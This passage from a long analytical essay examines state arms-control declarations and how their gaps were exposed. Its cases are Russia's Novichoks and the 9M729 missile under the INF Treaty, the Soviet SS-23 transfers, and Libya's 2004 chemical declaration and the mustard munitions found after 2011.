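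None of these tests could show who had made the agent. Russia's *Aide Memoire on Enhancement of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, submitted to the OPCW in April 2018, argued that a nerve agent carries no unique marker of the country that produced it, and that any modern laboratory with the right staff and equipment could make a Novichok. Hughes partly agrees. His experts thought that a well-equipped laboratory could perhaps make the agent, but would find it very difficult to do so safely and to such purity without the facilities a state might have. The purity therefore suggests that a state made the agent, but does not identify which one. The IAEA traced the uranium particles in Iran by comparing them with equipment from Pakistan, but nobody has publicly produced a Russian sample of Novichok for a similar comparison.

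The case against Russia depends much more on detective work. Two men travelling as Alexander Petrov and Ruslan Boshirov visited Salisbury on both days of that weekend and went close to Skripal's house on each of four walks. The inquiry found that the names were false and that both men had links to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Police found traces of Novichok in their hotel room, which they had not returned to after the attack, so they must have had the agent before anyone put it on Skripal's door handle.

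The attack also ruled out protective research as an explanation. Russia could have given that explanation for a small bottle of nerve agent in a military laboratory, but not for one used in an attempted murder.

### The poisoning of Alexei Navalny in 2020

In August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill in Siberia and was flown to Berlin. *Novichok and Murkier case of Navalny poisoning* (Roul, 2021) reports that a German military laboratory found a nerve agent of the Novichok group and that laboratories in France and Sweden confirmed the finding. The OPCW's designated laboratories then found traces of a Novichok agent in his blood and urine.

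These laboratories could not identify the maker either. But Navalny had fallen ill inside Russia, where a foreign poisoner would have had much more trouble reaching him. Russia asked the OPCW to send investigators. The organisation's head, Fernando Arias, later said the visit had not happened because of Russia's conditions, according to Daily Times' *Pressure mounts on Syria, Russia over chemical weapons*.

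### Russia's counterclaims

Russia maintains that it declared all its agents and production plants in 1997 and destroyed the whole stock under OPCW supervision. In the April 2018 paper, it dismissed Mirzayanov as a support worker who knew nothing about the real research. It argued that he had published no chemical details until his 2008 book, *State Secrets*, and that an American army laboratory had supplied them. But Vladimir Uglev, who had assisted the developer of the Novichoks, also spoke publicly about the programme. Mirzayanov had also gone to prison for revealing secrets, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that he knew nothing.

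Russia also said that Western laboratories had been studying the Novichoks since the 1990s. Some probably did have samples, and Hughes found it unsurprising that defence laboratories might hold the small quantities the Convention allows. This weakens any argument that only Russia could have supplied the agent, but it is irrelevant to what Russia itself held.

Sergey Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, said that one of the OPCW's laboratories had found a chemical in the Salisbury samples that does not occur in Russian nerve agents. The OPCW itself had added the chemical to track the samples. The former head of the OPCW's laboratory confirmed this, and Hughes accepted the explanation.

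Russian officials have also suggested that Britain staged the attack. To do so, British officials would have had to learn on the Saturday that two Russian visitors were going to Salisbury, then prepare a poisoning to blame on them. The two men would also have had to come back on the Sunday, when the poison was put on the door, and keep walking near the house. Hughes was sure this did not happen, but he accepted a few of Russia's lesser complaints, such as that Boris Johnson, then Britain's foreign secretary, had overstated what Vladimir Putin said about traitors in 2010.

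### Whether Russia had Novichoks in 1997

Britain told the UN Security Council in March 2018 that Russia had breached the Convention by failing to declare its Novichoks, according to Courthouse News' *At UN, Britain Says Russia Never Declared Nerve Agent*. The United States concluded in a 2020 compliance report that the 2018 attack indicated an undeclared weapons programme (The Washington Times (2020)). The attack is direct evidence only about 2018, so other evidence is needed for the years since Mirzayanov left the institute.

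Some of the evidence comes from British intelligence, which reported that Russia was still producing and stockpiling small quantities of Novichoks in the 2000s. An international group of journalists reported in 2020 that Russian military scientists had continued to work on Novichoks, according to The Moscow Times (2020). Hughes heard further evidence in secret. Applying the standard of a criminal court, he was "sure" that Russia's declaration was incomplete and that Russia had possessed Novichoks in 1997 and until at least 2018.

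He is very probably right, although the public evidence is much stronger for 2018 than for 1997. Outsiders cannot examine the secret evidence, and much of the intelligence came from the government accusing Russia. Russia's denial that the programme had existed also counts against it. If it had destroyed its Novichoks before joining the Convention, it could have said so, though it might then have had to admit that its declaration left out the sites that developed them.

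### Why no government challenged the declaration

Western governments knew about the Foliant programme by the 1990s. Costanzi and Koblentz explain that these governments did not try to add the Novichoks to the Convention's lists because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and drawing other countries' attention to a new class of nerve agents. Russia gave another reason in its 2018 paper, saying that changing the lists after 1993 could have delayed the treaty's entry into force.

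These are decent reasons for keeping the agents off a public list but weaker ones for not questioning Russia, since a government could have asked about Foliant through the OPCW without publishing a formula. The United States complained in its compliance reports in the 2000s that Russia's declaration was incomplete, but it never asked for a challenge inspection.

Governments probably also had other priorities. Russia was destroying 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons with foreign help, and a dispute over a small secret stock could have put that work at risk. An inspection might well have failed anyway, because the accusing government would have had to name a location in the world's largest country, and a few bottles are easy to move. If inspectors had found some agent, Russia could have said it was for protective research.

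The silence left the OPCW poorly informed. Its scientific advisers looked into the Novichoks after *State Secrets* appeared and reported in 2011 that very little information was public. In 2018 Russia, though it had not declared the agents itself, reasonably asked why the states whose scientists were studying them had never proposed adding them to the lists.

### The new lists of 2019

After the Salisbury poisoning, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of Novichoks to Schedule 1, the most strictly controlled list. Russia responded in November 2018 with its own proposal, which covered some of the same agents, another that Mirzayanov had described, and a different group that the United States had once studied as possible weapons. The OPCW's Executive Council backed the first proposal but did not recommend Russia's. Russia then objected to the first. In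 September 2019 Russia dropped the most disputed part of its proposal, and that November the member states adopted both proposals by consensus, changing the lists for the first time.

Since 7 June 2020, states have had to declare most facilities that make the listed agents, even for permitted purposes, and accept inspections there. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams of such chemicals a year for research or medicine are exempt. The new rules do not cover facilities that a state had already dismantled. In April 2018, a month after Britain accused it, Russia announced that it would demolish the institute's branch at Shikhany, where former Soviet scientists say the Novichoks originated. Demolition would have exempted Russia from declaring the site under the new rules, but not from its original duty to declare its development sites.

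### New accusations in 2025 and 2026

The Sturgess inquiry concluded in its December 2025 report that Putin must have authorised the attack on Skripal, according to L'Orient Today's *Putin authorised 2018 Novichok poisoning of ex-spy, UK inquiry says*. Two months later, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden accused Russia of killing Navalny, who had died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Their national laboratories had detected epibatidine, a toxin found in South American frogs, in samples from him. The five governments added that they were concerned "that Russia did not destroy all of its chemical weapons", according to the Government of Sweden's *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (2026).

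Epibatidine is weaker evidence on that point than the Novichoks, because the five governments cited only their own laboratories and Russia could have made or bought a small amount of the toxin long after 1997.

Russia called the accusations "absurd insinuations" in a note to the OPCW (Kyiv Post's *‘Absurd Insinuations’*) and argued that epibatidine falls outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its representative said that only the treaty on biological and toxin weapons covers such poisons (Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny*). The argument is poor because the Convention's definition covers any toxic chemical intended to kill, and its original lists included two natural toxins, ricin and saxitoxin. The United Kingdom (2026) told the OPCW in March that the organisation's director-general had confirmed that the Convention covers epibatidine, and called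 on Russia to answer the formal questions it had received under Article IX.

In November 2026 Russia won 46 votes and failed for the fourth time in a row to gain a seat on the OPCW's Executive Council, according to УНН's *росія вчетверте поспіль не потрапила до Виконавчої ради ОЗХЗ* (2026). Life.ru's *Россия обвинила ряд стран в фальсификации фактов в ОЗХО* (2026) reports that a day later Russia's deputy representative, Azar Dzhioev, told the annual conference that the country's accusers had offered neither proof nor even a plausible explanation for any of the incidents.

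## Missiles missing from the INF Treaty data exchanges

The United States twice learned of missiles that Moscow had not listed under the 1987 INF Treaty. The first were Soviet missiles in Eastern Europe, which became known in 1990 as communist rule there collapsed. The second was a new Russian cruise missile. American intelligence agencies identified it from its test flights, but the government did not publicly name it for years.

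The treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads, but not missiles on ships or aircraft. The two sides listed their missiles, launchers, bases, support equipment and buildings. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of the Data Base*, they also attached a diagram of every missile base, with its boundaries and the coordinates of its centre. The Americans inspected the declared places and kept a permanent post outside a missile factory at Votkinsk.

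The physicist Hafemeister (2005), who had worked for the Senate committee that oversaw the treaty, records in *Presidential Report to the Congress* that the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles by the end of May 1991. The Soviet lists contained some mistakes, which Soviet officials corrected in the summer of 1988, and two SS-12 missiles turned up at a base that should no longer have had them. Hafemeister attributes such lapses mostly to sloppiness.

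### The SS-23s in Eastern Europe

The SS-23, a mobile ballistic missile, was one of the types that the treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy. It declared 200 when it signed the treaty and 239 when the treaty entered into force. In October 1989 it announced that it had destroyed them all.

The following March, Newsday's *Soviet-Made Rockets May Violate Pact* (1990) reported that an American military mission driving through East Germany had photographed what it took to be a battalion of SS-23s with East German markings. Secretary of State James Baker wrote to the Soviet foreign minister asking for an explanation. That month East Germany also announced that it was destroying some SS-23s, and the official American account attributes the discovery to this announcement rather than the photographs. East Germany and Czechoslovakia, whose communist governments had recently fallen, both confirmed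 to American officials that they had received Soviet missiles, according to the Associated Press (1990).

American intelligence had missed the transfers. Henry Hyde, the senior Republican on the House intelligence committee, complained in *The SS-23 Issue* (1990) that without the political changes in Eastern Europe the United States would have been "totally in the dark". Early statements put the number of missiles anywhere from under 50 to about 100. The total was 72, with 24 each in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria, according to the Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997). The Soviet Union had declared 239, so nearly a quarter of the 311 known SS-23s were missing from the data exchange.

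The Soviet Union replied that it had transferred the missiles before it signed the treaty, and that the three countries had never joined the treaty. The treaty's wording made this a good defence. Article I, in NTI's *INF Treaty Text*, obliges each party to eliminate "its" missiles, and by late 1987 these arguably belonged to the countries that had received them. Transferring them after signing would have broken the treaty. East Germany's new government, which had little reason to protect Moscow, told the United States that the country had received its missiles in 1985. Hyde doubted that American intelligence could ever confirm the date from its own files, since it had not suspected that the missiles were there.

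In September 1991 the US arms control agency nonetheless told Congress that the Soviet Union had negotiated in bad faith. It also concluded that Soviet understandings with the three countries amounted to an undisclosed "program of cooperation", an arrangement for sharing a missile system with an ally. The treaty's rules on destruction covered re-entry vehicles, the front ends that carry a missile's warhead, once a country released them from such a programme. The agency found that the Soviet Union had probably violated the treaty by failing to destroy the re-entry vehicles.

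American negotiators had never asked about such programmes, partly, Hafemeister explains, because the United States had one too, for West Germany's Pershing I missiles, and did not want to discuss it. Hyde thought the comparison made the Soviet conduct worse, because everyone knew about the Pershings and Soviet diplomats had complained about them while hiding their own transfers. He is right about the hypocrisy, but a direct question during the negotiations would have forced Soviet officials either to disclose the missiles or to lie. The Soviet list may well have been accurate as a list of Soviet missiles, but it left the Americans with a false idea of how many SS-23s would survive the treaty.

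Germany and the Czech Republic destroyed their missiles in the 1990s. Slovakia finished in October 2000, and Bulgaria agreed to give up the last ones in May 2002, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*.

### How Russia tested the 9M729

After 1991 neither side should have had any banned missiles left to declare. Inspections continued until May 2001, and after that each government could check the other only with its own satellites and other sensors, as explained in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019) by UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute.

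*Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, from November 2018, is the fullest public American account of what happened next. Coats said that Russia had begun secretly developing a ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, probably by the mid-2000s. The treaty allowed either side to test a missile over long distances from a fixed launcher on land if it meant to base the missile on ships or aircraft. According to Coats, Russia first flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one.

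Each flight looked lawful by itself, because the long ones could have been tests of a naval missile and the short ones tests of a ground-launched missile with a range below the treaty's limit. But a missile that has flown 1,000 kilometres from a fixed launcher can fly just as far from a mobile one. The Diplomat's *US Intelligence Chief Clarifies the Nature of Russia's INF Treaty Violation* (2018) points out that the 9M729 therefore broke the treaty as soon as Russia put it on a mobile launcher.

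The American case thus depended on showing that the same missile had flown in both sets of tests. Russia apparently maintained that the long flights involved a different missile. Tracking a flight shows where a missile started and how far it went, but does not necessarily identify it. Identification was especially difficult here because the 9M729 closely resembled other cruise missiles from the same design bureau, Novator, and Russia was testing permitted cruise missiles at the same site. Coats thought Russia had counted on this for cover.

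### Ten years from the first tests to a public explanation

The United States took a long time to reach its conclusion, and longer to explain it:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2008 | Russia begins flight tests |
| Late 2011 | The Obama administration starts telling members of Congress about its concerns |
| May 2013 | The United States raises the missile with Russia |
| July 2014 | The State Department publicly accuses Russia, without naming the missile |
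| November 2016 | The two sides discuss the missile in the treaty's own commission for the first time |
| Late 2017 | The United States names the missile |
| November 2018 | Coats describes the pattern of tests |

*Russian Arms Control Compliance* (Ford, 2020) notes that American compliance reports for 2010 to 2013 stated that no issues had been raised under the treaty. Ford was the assistant secretary of state responsible for such matters when he wrote the paper. The statement may have been literally true, since the United States did not raise the missile with Russia until 2013, but readers would have thought there were no compliance problems.

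The Federation of American Scientists' *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty* offered two explanations for the six years between the first tests and the accusation. Either American agencies had disagreed about the missile's capability, or the early flights had stayed under 500 kilometres and a longer one came only in 2012 or 2013. Coats's account makes the second less likely, because he said the long flights came first. The agencies may have needed years to establish that the missile on the truck was the one they had already seen fly from the fixed launcher. Hyde had complained in 1990 that intelligence agencies demand far more evidence for a treaty violation than for other judgments. That caution is sensible when a mistake could wreck a treaty, but it gave Russia time to finish developing the missile.

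### Accusing without revealing sources

The United States gave Russia some details in private. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, these included Russia's own designation for the launcher vehicle, the names of the companies involved and the coordinates of the tests. UNIDIR considers it virtually certain that Russian officials knew which missile the Americans meant.

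The United States never gave Russia or the public its evidence that the missiles in the two sets of tests were identical. It showed some of its evidence to certain NATO allies, who supported its conclusion. The obvious reason for withholding the proof was that it might have led Russia to encrypt signals the United States was intercepting or to look for an informant. Coats said that Russian officials kept asking for more information to find out how the United States had caught them.

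The secrecy weakened the American case. Outsiders could not check it, and in February 2017, more than two years after the accusation, The Moscow Times still called the claims vague. Russia could correctly say that it had seen no proof. It acknowledged that the missile existed only after the United States published its name, and then did so quickly. This suggests that the Americans could have obtained the admission earlier with little risk to their sources, because a name reveals much less about a source than a recording or a photograph does.

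UNIDIR contrasts this with an earlier dispute over a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 required large early-warning radars to be on the edge of a country and face outward, so that they could not direct a national missile defence. In the early 1980s the United States detected one deep inside the Soviet Union. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space, but the violation was the radar's location, which anyone could see on a map. Three members of Congress visited the site in 1987, and Soviet representatives later conceded that the radar would be poor at tracking space objects. Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to dismantle it in September 1989.

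The two cases differed in Moscow's incentives as well as in the strength of the evidence. Gorbachev wanted a new treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, and American officials had reportedly told his government that the Senate might block it while the radar stood. Russia had much less to gain from conceding in the 2010s. By 2004 at the latest, according to Ford, it was openly seeking to end or change the INF Treaty. Full disclosure of the American evidence might therefore have persuaded many outsiders without persuading Russia to give up the missile.

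### Russia's answer

Once the name was public, Russia said the 9M729 was an improved missile for its Iskander-M system and complied with the treaty. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov told reporters on 26 November 2018 that Russia had fired it to its maximum range at the Kapustin Yar testing ground on 18 September 2017. He said it had flown less than 480 kilometres and called the American claims "fabrications".

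Even if Ryabkov described the flight accurately, it showed only that the missile could fly at least that far. A crew can shorten a test flight by loading less fuel or choosing a nearer target. The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could cover in its "standard design mode" before running out of fuel, so a single short flight could not show compliance. UNIDIR finds this definition rather vague, which gave the two governments another point to dispute.

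At a meeting in Geneva on 15 January 2019, according to press reports, Russian diplomats offered to display the missile and show that it could not reach the banned ranges. In return, the United States would show that its missile defence launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The Americans refused and insisted that Russia destroy the missile, its launchers and its supporting infrastructure.

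Russia held a display anyway on 23 January, at an exhibition centre near Moscow, for foreign military attachés and the press. It showed the 9M729's canister, the tube that carries and launches the missile. Russian officers said the 9M729 was slightly longer than the older 9M728 only because it had a larger warhead and guidance system. American and other NATO officials did not attend and dismissed the display as a public relations event.

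### What a display can prove

A display of a canister can establish how big the canister is, and therefore the greatest size of any missile that fits inside. It cannot show how much of that space holds fuel. For a cruise missile the rough relation is:

range ≈ usable fuel ÷ fuel burned per kilometre

Suppose a missile burns 0.2 kilograms of fuel per kilometre, an invented figure. It would need 100 kilograms to fly 500 kilometres and 300 kilograms to fly 1,500. A visitor who saw only the outside of the tube could not tell how much fuel the missile carried, or whether the extra length held a larger warhead, as Russia claimed, or a larger fuel tank.

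Andrea Thompson, the American under secretary of state for arms control, said that even inspecting the missile would not confirm how far it could travel. She was right about the canister on display, but inspectors who could open a missile, measure its tank and examine its engine could calculate its maximum range. It would have been harder to make sure that the missile they examined was the same as those in Russia's battalions, since Russia would have chosen which one to present. Inspectors would have had to pick missiles at random from units in the field, and the treaty no longer gave them the right to do so.

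### Russia's charges against the United States

Russia also accused the United States of breaking the treaty in three ways. It objected to the intermediate-range missiles that the United States fired as targets in missile defence tests, and to armed drones, which it considered equivalent to ground-launched cruise missiles. It had raised both complaints as early as 2000 or 2001, so it did not invent them to distract attention from the 9M729. The third, newer complaint concerned the MK-41, a launcher that US Navy ships use to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. The United States had installed MK-41s on land for missile defence interceptors, and Russia argued that these could also hold Tomahawks.

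According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the United States answered that its target missiles complied with the treaty and that armed drones behave like any other aircraft. It also said its land-based launchers were lawful. The drone charge was weak, since an aircraft that returns and lands is hard to call a missile. The launcher charge was more serious because the MK-41 does fire missiles of the banned range at sea, and UNIDIR writes that the United States failed to ease the concern. Inspections of the launchers might have helped, though none of these charges concerned the range of the 9M729.

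Russia later applied the American argument about the 9M729 to an American missile. In October 2021, after the treaty had ended, the United States tested its new Precision Strike Missile beyond its original design range of 499 kilometres. It fired the missile from a HIMARS, a truck that the US Army also uses to launch many shorter-range rockets. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*, Russia observed that this one test would have made every HIMARS launcher illegal under the treaty.

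### The end of the treaty and the missile's use in Ukraine

President Donald Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty, citing Russia's violation and China's absence from the treaty. The United States gave formal notice on 2 February 2019, Russia suspended its participation the same day, and the treaty ended on 2 August. Russia then promised not to deploy intermediate-range missiles, though Western governments said it already had. Russia dropped the promise in August 2025.

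That October, Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at his country. Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025) cites a second Ukrainian official, who counted 23 launches since 21 August and two in 2022. A military source said that one missile, fired on 5 October, had flown over 1,200 kilometres. Reuters also examined pictures of debris from an attack that day on Lapaiivka, a village more than 600 kilometres from Russian territory. Two fragments were marked 9M729. Jeffrey Lewis, a missile specialist at Middlebury College, said that the engine and other parts looked as he would expect.

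In February 2026, Reuters' *Images suggest Russia deployed 9M729 in Ukraine* reported that two experts had judged from further pictures that Russia had used the missile. A fuller copy of the story on ThePrint adds that Russia fired at least four more on 17 February. UNN's *Russia struck Kyiv on May 24 with a rare 9M729 missile* reported that debris with the same marking was found at a school in Kyiv after the attack. Dawn reported that when journalists asked the Kremlin about the first report, its spokesman referred them to the defence ministry.

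The figure of 1,200 kilometres comes from one unnamed source on one side of the war, but the wreckage at Lapaiivka is harder to dismiss. If Russia fired that missile from its own territory, it flew well beyond the 480 kilometres Ryabkov had called its maximum. Russia was free to give the missile a larger tank after the treaty ended, and the fragments don't show whether it did. It is much more likely, though, that the 9M729 could always fly this far and that the American accusation was correct. The wreckage gave outsiders physical evidence of the missile's range, which the United States had been unwilling to provide while the treaty was in force.

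## Libya's 2003 disclosures and the chemical weapons found after 2011

On 19 December 2003 Libya announced that it had been secretly trying to build nuclear weapons. It promised to end that program and give up its chemical weapons and longer-range missiles. Its declarations to the IAEA had been false for about 20 years, but it had not yet joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, so it had never filed a chemical declaration. It joined in February 2004 and filed one in March. That declaration left out several hundred filled munitions, which became known only after Libyan rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011.

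### The BBC China and the visiting experts

Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam approached British intelligence in March 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq. Months of secret talks followed, but by September Gaddafi seemed to be losing interest. On 3 October the United States and its allies diverted the BBC China, a German-owned ship sailing from Dubai to Libya, to an Italian port. Five containers labelled as used machine parts held thousands of centrifuge components from the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology to several countries. Four days later American officials gave the Libyans photographs of the parts and a recording of a phone call between Khan and the head of Libya's nuclear programme. A team of American and British intelligence experts arrived in Libya on 19 October.

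It is unclear how much the seizure of the ship influenced Gaddafi's decision to disarm. The Congressional Research Service's *Disarming Libya* mentions accounts of Libyan offers to disarm as early as 1992 and 1999, and Ploughshares' *How We Dodged Libya's Nuclear Bullet* argues that Gaddafi wanted Western contracts more than he wanted the weapons. He might well have disarmed anyway, but the seizure probably affected how much he was willing to show. William Tobey, who worked on Bush's National Security Council staff, makes this case in *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (2017), writing that intelligence persuaded the Libyans they were unlikely to succeed against "seemingly omniscient and omnipresent adversaries".

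The visitors could compare what the Libyans showed them with what their own governments already knew. On nuclear matters, the Libyans' disclosures matched that knowledge and went beyond it, including bomb designs that surprised the team. The comparison was much less useful for chemical weapons. American intelligence had estimated that Libya had 100 tonnes of mustard, an agent that blisters the skin and lungs, and Libya showed the team less than 25. The lower figure seems to have been roughly right, but the estimate was too inaccurate for anyone to have noticed that a tonne or two was missing.

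### The nuclear purchases and the missiles

Libya had bought almost all of its nuclear equipment abroad. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), Khan's network delivered 20 assembled centrifuges in 1997, with parts for 200 more. In 2000 Libya received two more advanced centrifuges, and it eventually ordered 10,000 of them. Parts for these arrived in large quantities from December 2002, but the rotors never came. Libya also acquired about two tonnes of uranium hexafluoride and documents on how to make a bomb. It said it had never put uranium into a centrifuge. In January 2004 the United States took away the centrifuge equipment.

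These purchases left records with suppliers, which helped inspectors to check Libya's account. For example, Libya declared 6,367 drums of uranium concentrate, bought between 1978 and 1981. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004) reports that inspectors counted every drum, tested the contents of 160 chosen at random, and weighed and sampled 23 others. Suppose that 2% of the drums had contained something else. The chance that 160 random tests would miss all of them is about:

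0.98^160 ≈ 0.04

Tests like these cannot reveal drums stored somewhere else, but the producers' documents also matched Libya's total.

Libya's first account of its nuclear history was incomplete. On 29 December 2003 it gave the IAEA a brief timeline that mentioned no contact with Khan's network before 1995. In early 2007 members of the network told the agency that the contacts had begun earlier. Libya then acknowledged that one of its officials had met Khan in January 1984 and turned down his offer, and that by 1991 it had made a deal with him for centrifuge drawings and some components.

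The timeline also omitted designs for four nuclear plants, including one meant to separate about 10 kilograms of plutonium a year. The IAEA learned of the designs from former employees of a company that had acted as a middleman for Libya, and in December 2006 Libya let inspectors see them on microfiche. The numbering of the two boxes that held the microfiche suggested that others were missing. Inspectors traced some of the engineers who had worked on the designs in 1986. The engineers had known that the work was secret and that the plants had to suit a hot, dry climate, but not who the client was.

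Libya had few documents from this period, which it blamed on repeated reorganisations. The IAEA therefore called Libya's statements about its nuclear programme "not inconsistent" with its findings. It uses this phrase only when it has no credible evidence against a state's account but too little information to confirm it. It used the stronger word "consistent" for the purchases after 1995, which it could check against payment and shipping records.

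These omissions look more like the result of haste and lost files than of concealment. Libya had already handed over bomb designs, so it had little to gain by hiding a 1984 meeting. The IAEA's board was also lenient. In March 2004 it found Libya in breach of its safeguards agreement but reported the matter to the Security Council "for information purposes only" (ElBaradei, 2004).

The missiles caused less trouble. Libya gave up its North Korean Scud-C missiles and their launchers. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2014), the longer-range missile programme was gone by mid-March 2004. A Libyan official had told Donald Mahley, the American in charge of the work in Libya, that he would not buy such "North Korean junk" again.

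### The chemical declaration of 2004

Libya declared 24.7 tonnes of mustard, as Horner recounts in *Libya Finishes Destroying Mustard Agent*. The Arms Control Association's *Last CW Materials Removed from Libya* also lists 1,390 tonnes of precursors, the chemicals used to make such agents. Libya had produced the mustard at Rabta, south-west of Tripoli, on a line hidden behind a wall in a pharmaceutical factory. It stored the agent in plastic jugs, many of them leaking, and the bombs it declared were empty.

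The number of bombs Libya reported had risen during the visits. In October 2003 Libyan officials told the intelligence team they had 1,500. In February 2004 they took experts to a desert ranch, unknown to Western intelligence, that held more than 2,800. They later disclosed another 742 in a garage belonging to the head of the weapons programmes, for a total of 3,563. When Mahley asked about the first figure, they said they had not yet believed in October that Gaddafi would go through with disarmament. Bulldozers had crushed all the declared bombs by early March.

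Libya declared about 2,000 tonnes of ordinary industrial chemicals that it had bought for weapons. It was required to declare them because of that purpose, but the OPCW would have had great difficulty proving the purpose if Libya had kept quiet. The British and American governments praised Libya for declaring them.

Outsiders relied on Libya's declaration when the civil war began. In an email of 5 March 2011, released in 2016, the State Department official Jacob Sullivan told Secretary of State Hillary Clinton that Libya no longer had any filled chemical munitions ready for quick use. WMD Junction's *Uprising in Libya* argued that Gaddafi would find a chemical attack extremely difficult because Libya had destroyed its bomb casings. The U.S. Department of State's *Condition (10) (C) Report* of August 2011 raised doubts about the Russian and Iranian declarations but not about the completeness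 of Libya's.

### What the new authorities found

On 2 October 2011 an official of the transitional government announced that artillery shells containing mustard gas had been found in a warehouse at Sabha, in southern Libya, according to Army Recognition's *Chemical weapons and ammunition artillery shells containing mustard gas found in Libya* (2011). *2011 Libyan Disclosures*, from the Indian defence institute IDSA, mentions reports of two undeclared sites. Libya told the OPCW about the find on 1 November and had submitted a formal declaration by 28 November, according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Prepares for More Libya Inspections*.

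Inspectors who visited from 17 to 19 January 2012 verified a quantity of mustard outside munitions, according to the OPCW (2012). At the new government's request, they also examined munitions, mostly artillery shells, and concluded that these were chemical weapons that Libya had to declare. By then the mustard and munitions were at Ruwagha, a desert depot about 700 kilometres from Tripoli that already held the declared stock. An OPCW spokesman said at the time that the shells were empty, according to CBS News' *Qaddafi had undeclared chemical weapon stockpile*. This was evidently wrong, since the OPCW later described Libya destroying mustard-filled shells.

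Westcott (2014), in *Libya destroys all useable chemical weapons*, lists 517 shells, eight 250-kilogram bombs and 45 plastic tubes of mustard made to fit inside bombs. The amount of agent varies between sources. A State Department report, in Iran Watch's copy of the *Condition (10) (C) Report* (2019), gives 1.3 tonnes for the shells and bombs. The OPCW's *Libya Completes Destruction of Its Bulk Sulfur Mustard Stockpile* (2013) gives 1.6 tonnes, probably because it includes the tubes. The larger figure fits the rest of the accounts. By May 2013 Libya had destroyed 22.3 tonnes of mustard and had 2.45 tonnes left that had turned semi-solid, as well as the filled munitions:

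22.3 + 2.45 + 1.6 = 26.35 tonnes

That is 1.65 tonnes more than Gaddafi's government declared in 2004, so it had withheld about 6% of its mustard.

Libya had destroyed just over half of its declared mustard when its equipment broke down in February 2011. It finished destroying the bulk liquid mustard on 4 May 2013. From November 2013, Libyan contractors trained in Germany and Sweden destroyed the munitions in a transportable oven, according to Time's *U.S. and Libya Destroys Last of Gaddafi's Chemical Weapons* (2014). They finished on 26 January 2014, according to the OPCW's *Libya Completes Destruction of Its Category 1 Chemical Weapons* (2014).

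Destroying the precursors took longer. In 2016 workers at Ruwagha moved the main remaining chemicals out of corroded tanks and found 220 tonnes less than the records showed, a shortfall of nearly a third. Libya blamed leaks, spills and evaporation and corrected its declaration, according to its *Annual Report to the Conference of the States Parties* (2017). It shipped the remainder to Germany for destruction. Counting what Libya had already destroyed at home, 95% of its precursors were gone by the end of October 2017, and the rest have since been destroyed.

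### Why Gaddafi's government withheld them

No public document contains an order to hide the munitions, and no official has publicly explained the omission.

Poor records are a possible explanation, especially if the shells were foreign. The State Department believes that Iran supplied the shells and bombs in 1987, during Libya's war with Chad. If so, they had nothing to do with Rabta, and the scientists who helped to prepare the declaration might not have known about them. This would also explain why the munitions were missed by inspectors, who could have accounted for every litre of mustard made at Rabta without noticing any from another country. The new government did not know where the shells had come from and asked the OPCW to seek information from member states. The OPCW did so in December 2012, and Iran did not reply.

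The evidence for an Iranian origin is not public. Iran Watch's copy of the *Condition (10)(C) Report* (2013) mentions only "reports" of a transfer, but by 2019 the State Department itself assessed that the transfer had taken place. If that assessment is correct, Iran's declaration was also incomplete, because it left out the transfer.

Officials may have known about the undeclared weapons in 2004, even if the paperwork was missing in 2011. Somebody had been storing hundreds of mustard shells, which are dangerous to keep, and the national declaration should have included the army's holdings. The omission of the 45 tubes is even harder to explain as an oversight. Libya's own bombs were designed to hold plastic canisters of mustard, so the tubes may well have come from the programme whose staff were briefing the inspectors.

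Gaddafi's government more likely kept the munitions on purpose, as a small reserve. The declared stock was almost useless in an emergency, because somebody would first have had to pour mustard from leaking jugs into canisters. The hidden munitions were the only ones already filled. However, there is no sign that Gaddafi's forces used the hidden munitions in 2011, even as they were losing the war.

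The documents support deliberate withholding better than an oversight, and the likeliest motive is distrust of the bargain, which would have been a good reason to keep a reserve, but they prove neither. Libyan officials said distrust was why they understated the number of bombs in October 2003. That explanation fits the shells less well, because by March 2004 the officials knew that Gaddafi was serious and still left the shells out. Libya's later complaints cannot explain the original omission, though they might explain why it never corrected the declaration. In 2007 it cancelled a contract for American help with destroying the mustard, and an Arms Control Association article reports that Libyans no longer regarded their case as a model.

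### Libya as a model

The Bush administration held up Libya as an example for other states. Its defenders can point out that the undeclared weapons were militarily trivial. Suppose that six guns each fired five shells a minute. They would use up the whole hidden stock in:

517 ÷ (6 × 5) ≈ 17 minutes

Libya had also surrendered its nuclear programme, which mattered far more, and the 2011 find did not cast doubt on that.

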